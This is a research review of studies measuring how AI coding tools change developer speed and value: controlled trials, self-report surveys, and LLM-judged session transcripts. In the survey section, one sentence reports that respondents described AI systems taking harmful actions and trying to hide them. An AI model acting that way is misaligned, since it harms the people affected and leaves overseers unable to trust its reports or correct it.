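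*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which Google gave 96 of its engineers the same task in the summer of 2024. They had to change ten existing C++ files so that a product's messages would go into Google's storage system, and then make all the tests pass. Half of them worked with three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and edited code on written instructions. All three were already available to every engineer at the company, so the control group had to switch off tools that some of them used regularly.

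Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, the saving was 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. Without the adjustment, the interval for the difference between the groups, on a logarithmic scale, just excludes zero. Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more from AI, whereas Peng and Cui found larger gains among less experienced developers. Their data can't support this suggestion, because if seniority made no difference to the effect of AI, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 71% of the time.

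### Why these results differ from METR's

| Trial | Tools | People and work | Outcome | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | Freelancers, one set task | Time | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Staff of three companies, their normal work | Pull requests per week | +26% (+6% to +46%) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own, 2024 | Google engineers, one set task | Time | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
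| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Maintainers of large projects, their own tasks | Time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

For time, a minus sign in the last column is good news for AI, and for pull requests a plus sign is.

METR's trial used the newest tools and found the worst result, so the quality of the tools can't explain the difference, but the kind of work probably can. Peng and colleagues asked participants to write a small web server, which is a standard exercise, and Copilot's training data included a great deal of public code. The instructions contained everything participants needed to know, and the job was over when the tests passed. METR's developers chose real jobs from projects they had worked on for years. They knew things about the code that no instructions contained, and a reviewer still had to accept the result. Peng and colleagues also paid for speed, which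 rewards people for accepting any suggestion that passes the tests. METR deliberately avoided such a bonus.

Familiarity with the code seems to matter more than years of experience. Google's engineers were professionals, but none had seen the ten files before, so AI could save them time finding their way around. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers most on the tasks they knew best. A senior programmer who has just joined a project may therefore resemble Google's engineers more than METR's, and one who has maintained it for ten years may gain little. This is only the most plausible explanation for the trials' different results, because no trial has deliberately varied familiarity while keeping everything else the same.

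Cui and colleagues' result is hard to compare with the others because it counts finished units of work. A developer who completes 26% more pull requests in the same hours spends 21% less time on each, which matches Google's estimate. But developers also attend meetings, plan and review, so if Copilot led them to spend more of the week writing code, they would complete more pull requests even if each took as long as before. They might also split their work into smaller pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That is reasonable for 2022 and 2023, when Copilot suggested a few lines at a time, but it would be a weaker assumption for coding agents, which can produce a whole pull request at once.

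### What happens to the code later

All four trials end when the code is finished. If AI helped people write code quickly but others then struggled to change that code, some of the time saved would be lost later. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

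The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and their finished code was about as good, as measured by a score that penalises known structural problems and by how much of the program its tests covered. Any advantage or disadvantage was small and very uncertain. This removes the objection that the time saved in other trials is lost when someone later changes the code, at least for a small program and a single change. Many participants did not finish in one sitting, and for them Borg and colleagues largely had to rely on self-reported times, which makes the comparison less precise. The experiment also largely predates coding agents. Borg and colleagues leave to future studies the risks that code will grow too long because it is so easy to generate and that developers will understand less of what they submit.

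*Echoes of AI* also reports a large speed-up, but it comes from the first stage of the study, and only the second was randomized. When adding the original feature, participants with AI took 30.7% less time at the median, and the estimated gain for habitual AI users was 55.9%, almost exactly the 2022 Copilot figure. The researchers let people work as they preferred in this stage, and gave AI only to those who already used it regularly and liked it. Fast programmers may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the speed-up may not be due to AI alone. The researchers did not randomize this stage because people who like AI are more likely to break the rules when told to work without it.

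Two of the earlier experiments that the researchers review suggest that results depend on the setting. At ANZ Bank in Australia, around 100 engineers solved algorithmic exercises in Python 42% faster with Copilot. At a multinational company, an experiment with 51 developers found no statistically significant change in the automatic records of their work, although 84% of the people surveyed reported positive changes in their daily work. With so few developers, the experiment could have missed a real effect, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

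Borg and colleagues expected it would soon be hard to find developers who had little contact with AI. The trial at Microsoft had already ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. METR had the same problem on a larger scale when it tried to repeat its own trial.

### METR's second trial

METR (2026) began the repeat in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. The design was the same as before, but many developers now used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The data cover 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

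| Group | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speed factor (range) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI. METR's post reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, which would ordinarily mean a slowdown, but the figure is a change in time, like the +19% of the first trial.

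A second misreading spread online in the spring. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained of posts announcing that METR had found an "18% productivity boost". The arithmetic is wrong, since an 18% cut in time is a 22% gain in speed. More seriously, the figure comes from ten people, its interval includes zero, and the posts left out the 47 developers for whom AI made almost no measurable difference and METR's own warning that the data are unreliable.

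Improvements in the tools during 2025 probably account for some of the shift from +19% to −18%. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen, since those who disliked the idea of working without AI had a reason to decline. The returning developers also brought different tasks. The new developers' result is puzzling too, because they worked partly on small, young projects, where METR had expected AI to help more than in large, old ones. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that the groups may not differ at all.

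### How the design broke down

METR's method depends on participants submitting a fair sample of their work and doing some of it without AI. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One of the original participants wrote that they would like to help but "also I really like using AI!" A new recruit compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

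Some developers did not join the trial, and METR reports that more of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The developers who stayed out are those who expect the most from AI, so the estimate is too low if their expectations are right. The first trial gives a reason to doubt those expectations, since its developers expected large time savings but lost time. The pay cut probably kept more developers away, but METR can't separate its effect from that of growing attachment to AI.

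Others joined but withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had done this, but the share of tasks they withheld is unknown. To see how this biases the result, suppose that each of a developer's tasks takes an hour by hand, and that AI cuts half of them to 20 minutes and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves a third of the total time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 22%, and if they withhold all of them, it will show none. Random assignment can't correct this because it applies only to tasks that people submit. This bias is more plausible than the one from missing developers, because it requires only that developers have some idea of which tasks AI suits best. Developers in the first trial did, even though they overrated AI in general.

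Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This damages a trial more directly than withholding does, because it happens after the coin flip and makes the two groups unequal. If developers drop the tasks that would be most tedious by hand, the remaining tasks without AI are the quicker ones, and AI again looks less useful than it is. METR's adjustment for forecast time may correct part of this, but only to the extent that developers foresaw which tasks would take a long time.

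Parallel work also makes time harder to measure. While an agent is busy on one task, its user often turns to an unrelated one. A developer who supervises two agents for an hour and counts the full hour for both tasks reports two hours of work, which makes AI look half as fast as it was. A developer who counts only the minutes spent typing instructions may leave out attention that the agent needed, which makes AI look faster. The direction of the error depends on each person's habits, so researchers cannot correct for it afterward. METR calls the recorded times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

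METR mentions two further problems that it considers less severe. Some developers had started choosing tasks that suit agents. The time they save on those tasks is a poor measure of the gain in the value of their work as a whole, for the same reasons that uplift on new tasks differs from value uplift. Submitting such tasks to the trial would also raise the estimate, whereas withholding tasks lowers it. Other developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Time savings understate the benefit of AI when it improves the work and overstate it when it makes the work worse.

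METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The reasoning is sound for the tasks developers withheld and the enthusiasts who didn't take part, but a strict lower bound also requires accurate times, which the use of parallel agents rules out. METR thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. This belief rests mainly on conversations with participants, and the first trial found that such self-reports were off by about 40 points, which is a reason for caution. The participants' behaviour is also some evidence, since people who turn down paid work, or leave it unfinished, to avoid working without a tool must at least value the tool.

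Bowley goes further than METR in saying that developers now depend on AI so much that they won't work without it. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and 57 people did supply data. METR also expects the problem to grow as the tools improve.

### How large could the missing gains be?

METR published the data, and in March 2026 the blogger TFD used them to see how much the effect of AI varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reconstructed METR's regression and found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. If AI saved much more time on some of these tasks than on others, it might have saved even more on the tasks that people held back because they expected AI to help so much.

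The variation was modest. Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. To compare developers, TFD used a model that estimates a separate effect for each one but pulls the estimates towards the group's average, so that a few lucky tasks don't make someone look exceptional. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

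TFD then made a rough allowance for selection by assuming that half of the data is missing and that the missing half resembles the most favourable part of the observed half. For the whole sample, adding the 7-point difference between the two kinds of task to the observed 6% gives 13% for the missing tasks and an average of about 9.5%. For the most sped-up developer, the same method gives 25% for the observed tasks and 32% for the missing ones, which average 28.5%. The mean of those two averages is about 19%, or 20% in TFD's unrounded version, which corresponds to a speed factor of 1.25x.

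TFD chose every step to favour large gains and does not offer 20% as a best guess. For example, the hour-long threshold made the two kinds of task look more different. The post also gives no intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance. TFD assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, which is more than METR's "minority" would suggest. For these reasons, the adjusted figure looks generous.

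The estimate could still be far too low, because the method can't account for tasks unlike any in the data. The developer who held back 20-hour jobs that AI could finish in two expected a saving of 90%, well outside the range that TFD extrapolates from. If such jobs would take up a fifth of someone's working time without AI, and AI saves 6% on the rest, the total saving is about 23%. If they would take up half, it is 48%. The total therefore depends heavily on how common these jobs are, which the data don't show because people choose which tasks to submit.

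### Six other ways to measure

METR set out six directions for its further work. Three of them keep the comparison between people or tasks with AI and without it.

A shorter and more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, might persuade developers to submit all their tasks and finish the ones they are assigned to do without AI. Few developers will give up AI for months, but more might do so for a week. The cost would be considerable, since pay in the first trial came to about $300 per task. A short trial also leaves out long tasks. Someone who has not written code by hand for a year could be slow for the first few days without AI, which would inflate the measured benefit of AI.

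Alternatively, METR could give everyone the same task, as Peng and Google did. Participants could not withhold tasks, and the researchers could judge every result by the same standard. But the result would apply only to that task, and participants could not use the knowledge of their own projects that seems to have mattered so much in 2025. People who refuse to work without AI would still stay away. METR has since used a fixed task in its pilot with the fine-tuning script, where it avoided refusals by giving everyone AI.

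The remaining option in this group is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then have less reason to sort their tasks by how well AI suits them. However, METR expects more developers to refuse to take part, since half would have to give up AI entirely. The comparison also becomes much noisier, because the two groups contain different people, who vary in skill and in the kind of work they do. Cui and colleagues randomized people and teams in this way, and even with thousands of developers they could not tell a 6% gain from a 46% one.

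The other three directions don't need a group that works without AI, so METR doesn't have to persuade anyone to join one. METR will continue to observe its pool of developers and study records of AI use, which range from totals, such as the share of GitHub changes written by Claude Code (about 4%, according to a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis that METR mentions), to transcripts of single sessions. These records don't show what would have happened without AI. Questionnaires can reach people who would never join a trial, but their results are subject to the perception gap, which METR hopes to narrow with better questions and studies of how people spend their working hours.

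Finally, METR builds tests of what agents can do on their own. These can run on every new model within days and need no volunteers. But tests that score only the agent's finished code leave out the time people spend explaining a task, waiting for the agent and checking its work, which also affects uplift.

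## What workers say in surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on how METR asked about value.

### Who answered, and what METR asked

The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's professional contacts, and also surveyed its own employees. It paid about 70% of respondents, $200 each on average. The respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

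Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR suspects that those who did had thought a lot about the topic or had unusual views on AI. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, but they are not typical programmers either.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value, all for the period around March 2026:

- **Speed:** how much AI had changed the time that tasks take.
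- **Months:** how many months people would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". An answer of two months means a value uplift of 2x.
- **Copies:** how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but without AI, a team would have to hire to replace the respondent.
- **Fraction:** what fraction of the value would remain without AI. An answer of one half also means 2x.

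METR let respondents judge value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, if an academic spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, the speed uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work.

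Given cases like this, METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. Perhaps few respondents had changed their work that much. But METR also thinks people often answer such questions with speed in mind, and that value is harder to estimate. If some respondents reported speed when METR asked about value, the medians of 1.4x to 2x are too high as well.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is close to the gain of about 32% that developers perceived in its 2025 trial, when they were actually slower with AI. The comparison is loose because the trial measured time and the survey asked about value, but METR thinks gains in time and value were probably close in the trial, since participants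 didn't seem to change which tasks they did. Unless AI helped the survey's respondents much more in early 2025 than it helped the trial's developers, their 1.3x is too high. A similar error in the 2026 answers would be harder to detect because no trial has produced a reliable figure for that year.

### How METR checked the answers

METR received 359 responses. It gave each one points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more experience with agents than with AI tools in general, or reporting a gain on one measure and a loss on another, and removed the ten responses with more than five points. About two thirds of the respondents had at least one suspicious answer, and by far the most common was a set of working hours that added up to an impossible total. Most of the main results don't depend on how strict the filter is, but the 3x median for speed can change with it.

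Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated. The months and fraction questions gave noticeably different results, though they should have matched more closely, since someone who would need two months to do a month's work without AI would produce about half the value in one month. METR had also expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, because two people sharing one job lose time coordinating, but found no clear sign of this. Respondents seem to have had a rough sense of their gain but been unable to convert it reliably from one form into another.

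Even if the answers to the four questions agreed perfectly, they could still be wrong. Someone who overestimates how long the work would take without AI will give answers that are too high on all four.

METR therefore looked for outside evidence on the most extreme claims. Seven people had given answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions:

- For two of them, METR could see public results of their work with AI, and it is confident that both overstated the gain in value.
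- Two others made claims about what agents could do that METR found suspicious.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as greater value.
- For the remaining two, METR had too little information to judge.

METR could not confirm any tenfold gain in value. This is weaker evidence about the typical respondent, because the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors, and seven extreme answers out of 349 barely affect a median. METR considers the medians plausible but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought about the questions longer.

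METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the perception gap in the 2025 trial, making them more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different work from other respondents, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Telling a random half of a new sample about the trial would show whether knowing about it lowers people's estimates, but the real gain would still have to be measured to know whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

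As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for one month. METR takes this as broadly consistent with a value gain of around 2x, but calls the evidence weak for several reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and METR checked only some of the estimates. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole salary. The question was hypothetical, and most of the value employees produce goes to their employers. Workers might also pay to keep a tool that makes their job more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them more productive.

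### Why people misjudge their own gains

Nobody can observe how productive the same person would have been without AI, so researchers can check self-estimates only against a trial. METR knows of only one study that surveyed people and measured their gains on the same scale, its own 2025 trial, in which participants overestimated their gains. The 2022 Copilot experiment came close to this design, and its participants underestimated theirs. People clearly make large errors in estimating their gains, but two experiments with different tools can't show how large the error is among people who use agents in 2026.

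Surveys have tended to report larger gains than field experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. The tools improved in between, so some of the difference may reflect a real increase in productivity gains.

METR's survey indirectly supports the idea that Cadillac tasks inflate the answers, because respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, as predicted. However, METR did not observe which tasks respondents had taken up. For the same reason, METR (2026) treats time savings estimated from session logs as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

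People may also mistake easier work for faster work. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, about 60% reported saving less than one hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied but reported saving no more than about half an hour, and over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

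Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers suggest what else they liked. Several felt more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search websites for help. One, who was upgrading 30 to 40 software libraries, had stopped visiting Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey counts somewhat against the idea that people just turn their liking for a tool into minutes saved, since many respondents gave quite different answers to the two questions. It can't rule out a smaller distortion, because Chen and colleagues had no measured times to compare with the answers. METR's 2025 trial didn't settle the question either.

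People may also forget the time they spend waiting for AI and correcting its output. In the 2025 trial, developers believed a 119-minute job had taken 80 minutes, but waiting and correcting took only about 15 minutes, so forgetting that time could explain less than half of the error. Coding agents may have made the problem worse, since they run for longer and people often supervise several at once. METR found that even times recorded during its second trial were unreliable for people who supervised several agents, and remembered times are unlikely to be more accurate.

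The last source of error is that people choose whether to answer. METR can't compare its respondents with the 98% who ignored its emails, but GitHub could make a similar comparison. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that GitHub emailed in early 2022 to 17,420 people who were testing Copilot. GitHub matched 2,047 answers with records of how each person used the tool. It also had records for everyone else, and the respondents accepted a slightly larger share of Copilot's suggestions than users in general. So the people who answered were somewhat keener on the tool, or better served by it. The difference was small, but it could be larger in METR's survey, which only 2% of recipients answered, compared with about 12% for GitHub's.

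### What perceived productivity follows

GitHub's data also show which aspects of using Copilot go with feeling productive. Respondents rated 12 statements about productivity, satisfaction, efficiency and similar matters, including "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ziegler and colleagues averaged each person's ratings into one score and compared it with many measures of use, including how often Copilot offered suggestions, how much code people accepted per hour, and how much of the accepted code remained after periods of 30 seconds to ten minutes.

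The best predictor of the ratings was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that a user accepted. Whether the code survived was a weaker predictor. This is a little surprising, because a suggestion that someone accepts and soon deletes wastes time. A plausible explanation is that people remember a suggestion looking right better than they remember repairing it later, which would make them overestimate how much the tool helps.

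The evidence for this reading is thin, however. The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity was 0.24, so differences in acceptance account for only about 6% of the variation in the scores. Ziegler and colleagues write that acceptance drives perceptions, but the study can't establish causation. People with easier work might both accept more suggestions and feel more productive. All the researchers worked for GitHub, which had an interest in finding a simple usage measure of productivity. The result also may not apply to people who give tasks to agents, since they review finished pull requests instead of accepting code a few lines at a time.

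Ziegler and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that bear more directly on the accuracy of surveys. One compared Copilot with an older code-completion tool among 25 participants, and found no significant correlation between how long people took and what they said afterwards. The other tested a plugin that turned written requests into code. Participants spoke well of it, but it did not significantly improve their speed or correctness. Both studies had so few participants that they could have missed a real effect.

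### Perceived and measured effects across the literature

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It takes 167 results from the 27 papers that set out to study productivity and classifies each as positive, neutral, negative or mixed. It also separates what developers perceived from what researchers measured.

| Kind of measure | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number of results |
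|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived, such as ratings and interviews | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% | 90 |
| Objective, such as recorded times and pull requests | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% | 77 |

Objective results were negative about twice as often as perceived ones, and more often neutral. A standard statistical test suggests the difference is not due to chance. But the test treats all results as independent, and some papers contributed several, so Wittig and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They also recorded only the direction of each result, so a 2% gain and a 200% gain both count as positive. Many of the perceived and objective results come from different people doing different work. The review therefore supports the idea that perceptions are too favourable, but it can't show by how much.

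Part of the difference comes from how researchers word their questions. A typical item is "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it did harm, and the researcher can't tell which. GitHub's statement has the same flaw. At BNY Mellon, the options ran from "no time savings" to "2+ hours per week". Respondents couldn't report a loss, and they couldn't report a twofold speed-up because the top option begins at a saving of only 5% of a 40-hour week. METR's respondents could write any factor, including one below 1. The difference in answer options may explain some of the contrast between BNY Mellon, where most people report saving less than an hour a week, and METR's survey, where the median is 3x, though the two groups also used different tools.

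Other surveys have also found widespread perceived gains. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 developers at a technology company. In it, 88% perceived a productivity gain, and all but one of those who estimated its size put it at 25% or more. The paper also reviews 35 earlier surveys, in which productivity was the most commonly named benefit. So many similar answers are good evidence that people find the tools useful, but much weaker evidence for the size of the gain, because all of these surveys lack a counterfactual.

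Reported gains don't always rise as the tools improve. Atlassian, which sells tools for managing software teams, surveyed more than 1,500 software practitioners in 2026. According to Gupta (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*, 25% said AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year before, but 87% said it helped them deliver work faster. Atlassian blames delays elsewhere in the process, such as meetings and searching for information. Different people may also have answered each year, or developers may have grown used to AI and forgotten how slow some work once was.

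Employers' expectations could lead workers to overstate what they gain from AI. ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports that six in ten respondents to an Atlassian survey say their employer treats AI use as a measure of productivity, and four in ten say they use AI more than they need to because they feel it is expected. These workers may also hesitate to report that AI does little for them, especially if their employer runs the survey.

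### What surveys can do that trials cannot

A company can survey hundreds of people within days without slowing their work. Researchers can also ask about things that are hard to measure in a trial, such as the value of work spread over months, or the tasks people would have skipped without AI. METR's respondents also described cases in which AI systems had taken harmful actions and tried to hide them. Researchers can also survey the same group repeatedly as the tools change. METR wants to do this with its own respondents, partly to see whether those who expected 2.5x for March 2027 report it then. If they did, their reports would be consistent with their expectations, but this would not show that either figure was correct.

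METR's main advice to AI companies that track their own research is to define the quantity they ask about more carefully, and to ask about value instead of speed. It argues that value is closer to what matters, which is an employee's contribution to AI progress. Even accurate answers about value would leave out contributions that AI makes without a person, and changes in how the company is organised.

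METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who make decisions about spending on AI tools and might give less biased answers than the people using them. Managers see the work of several people before and after they adopt AI. But METR hasn't tested whether their estimates are better, and there is some reason for doubt, since 64% of the leaders in Atlassian's survey associated more AI use with better outcomes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean and are interested in forecasting AI. It cares more about this than about an unbiased sample. Asking these employees would reduce confusion between speed and value, but people who follow AI forecasts closely may also have strong opinions about the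 answer.

METR would shorten its next survey because many participants complained of fatigue. It would also ask employers what their workers' access to AI is worth, and ask workers how much they value other useful tools, for comparison. Its most ambitious idea is to give answers to the salary question real consequences by taking away some respondents' AI tools for a month, with a known probability. This would give people a reason to answer honestly, but METR would again have to find workers willing to risk a month without AI.

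## Estimates from logs of AI sessions

A log of an AI session records what a person asked for, what the AI produced and the time of each message. Researchers with these logs don't need workers to remember how long they spent, but they still need to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Asking people to make this estimate for thousands of sessions would take too long, so recent studies use a language model, and their results depend on how accurate the model's estimates are.

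### Turning transcripts into a speed-up factor

Amy Deng tried the method at METR in February 2026, on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven technical staff had produced in January. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did between the person's messages. Changes to code stay in full.
2. GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, acts as the judge. It works out which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who already knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output without AI.
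3. Deng measures the time the person spent by counting the ten-minute windows of the day in which they typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person wrote to several agents in it.
4. She divides the judge's total for the day by the person's time.

Someone who typed messages in 18 ten-minute windows is counted as having worked three hours. If the judge estimates that the day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, the speedup factor is 4.

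Deng told the judge to leave out work that exists only because of AI, such as setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs the agent introduced. Rejected and abandoned requests count as zero.

Session length would be a poor substitute for the ten-minute windows, because people leave sessions open for hours or days. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, waiting for the human made up 92% of the elapsed time. The windows are also crude, since one short message counts as ten minutes and half an hour of reading without typing counts as almost nothing. A tenth of the pauses in the *TraceLab* data lasted more than about 20 minutes, and a log can't show whether the person was studying the output or was away.

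Deng's factors run from about 1.5x to 13x, a range that allows for chance variation between days. The best estimates for each person are somewhat closer together:

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.2 | 3.0 |
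| F | 3.2x | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Multiplying A's factor by A's hours gives roughly 130 hours of unaided engineering on a typical day. That is hard to believe as a measure of productivity, though it may be a fair estimate of how long A's output would take to reproduce without AI.

### How well the judge guesses

Deng compared the judge with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another 8 from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The judge's estimates were usually higher than the human ones and typically within a factor of two to three of them, with some larger misses. The correlation on a log scale was 0.83.

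Deng notes that this is higher than the 0.67 that human developers scored in a test by Anthropic. But Anthropic compared developers' forecasts with the hours they later recorded, whereas Deng compared the judge with other people's guesses. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the staff would score well on her test.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are at the right level, since a judge that always doubled the true time would still have a correlation of 1. Epoch AI, a research institute, found this problem when it applied Deng's approach to the pull requests of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three judges from different companies ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

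Epoch found that 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would take at least 24 hours unaided, up from 2% a year earlier. The rise is more believable than either percentage because the same judges scored every quarter, but it could partly reflect longer code rather than more useful code.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, tried AI estimates of how long its tasks take a person, but found them not reliable enough and used human estimates instead.

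Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of transcripts, but a tendency to guess high doesn't. Deng gives several reasons to expect one:

- The judge tends to assume success when a person leaves a session without complaint.
- It sees each transcript alone, so it misses work that a later session undid or repeated.
- Agents break work into small steps that a human would skip, and some of this overhead gets into the estimate.
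- Staff mostly do what they specialise in, and would finish sooner than a generic experienced engineer.

She also asked several colleagues at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the method's best estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This suggests that the judge's figures are too high, since developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates in its survey, so they may be unusually cautious.

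Deng claims only that the method can tell apart speed-ups of 1x, 10x and 100x. That seems right, so the differences in speed-up between most of her colleagues are too small to interpret with confidence.

### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

Even a perfect judge would measure uplift only on the tasks people chose once they had AI, because those are the tasks in the transcripts. One staff member estimated times for eight pull requests. This person would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time. Counting that work as worthless would cut the person's uplift factor by almost half, but it presumably had some value, so the right correction is smaller.

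In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' spending on AI measures, respondents likewise said that much of their agent use went on unfamiliar code or on tasks they would otherwise have put off. This also weakens one of Deng's reasons for expecting high estimates, because a person working in unfamiliar code would need longer than the experienced engineer whose time the judge estimates. The judge's estimates for such tasks may therefore be too low.

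People also do work that never appears in a transcript. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings at 1x, which yields 2.5x overall. This average weights each factor by the hours the researcher now spends on that activity. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, with 16 hours of coding and 4 of meetings.

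Suppose the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI. The work of that old day now takes one hour of coding and four of meetings, so uplift on old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6x. By METR's square-root formula, value uplift is 2x. If the researcher instead coded for one hour a day before AI, the old day's work would now take 7.25 hours, and uplift on old tasks would be 1.1x. The transcripts are the same in both cases, so they can't show which figure is right.

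Deng calls the bound "soft" because someone who gains much more from AI on tasks outside Claude Code could have an overall uplift above the factor estimated from the transcripts. She thinks this is unlikely for her colleagues.

### Running several agents at once

The staff who ran more agents at once had higher factors. Staff member A, who is far ahead on both measures, often has ten or more terminal sessions open and writes detailed plans so that agents can work alone for one to three hours or more. The transcript method is better suited to concurrent agents than METR's second trial was, because it counts a person's attention once however many agents are running.

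Deng suggests that METR's 2025 trial, in which developers completed tasks one at a time, may understate what AI can do for people who work like A. She wants future trials to allow parallel work. But data from seven people can't show that running more agents causes the higher factors, and the extra tasks may be less valuable.

A's most extreme transcript shows how this could happen. With two messages, A had an agent evaluate 23 knowledge-graph tools (software for storing facts as linked entries) against a written specification. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, a factor of 196. A person without AI might well have looked at three or four of the tools and picked one. Such cases don't account for A's overall result, since the mean and median factors across A's transcripts are fairly close, but the estimates for less extreme transcripts may also include work that A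 wouldn't have done without AI.

### From conversations to the whole economy

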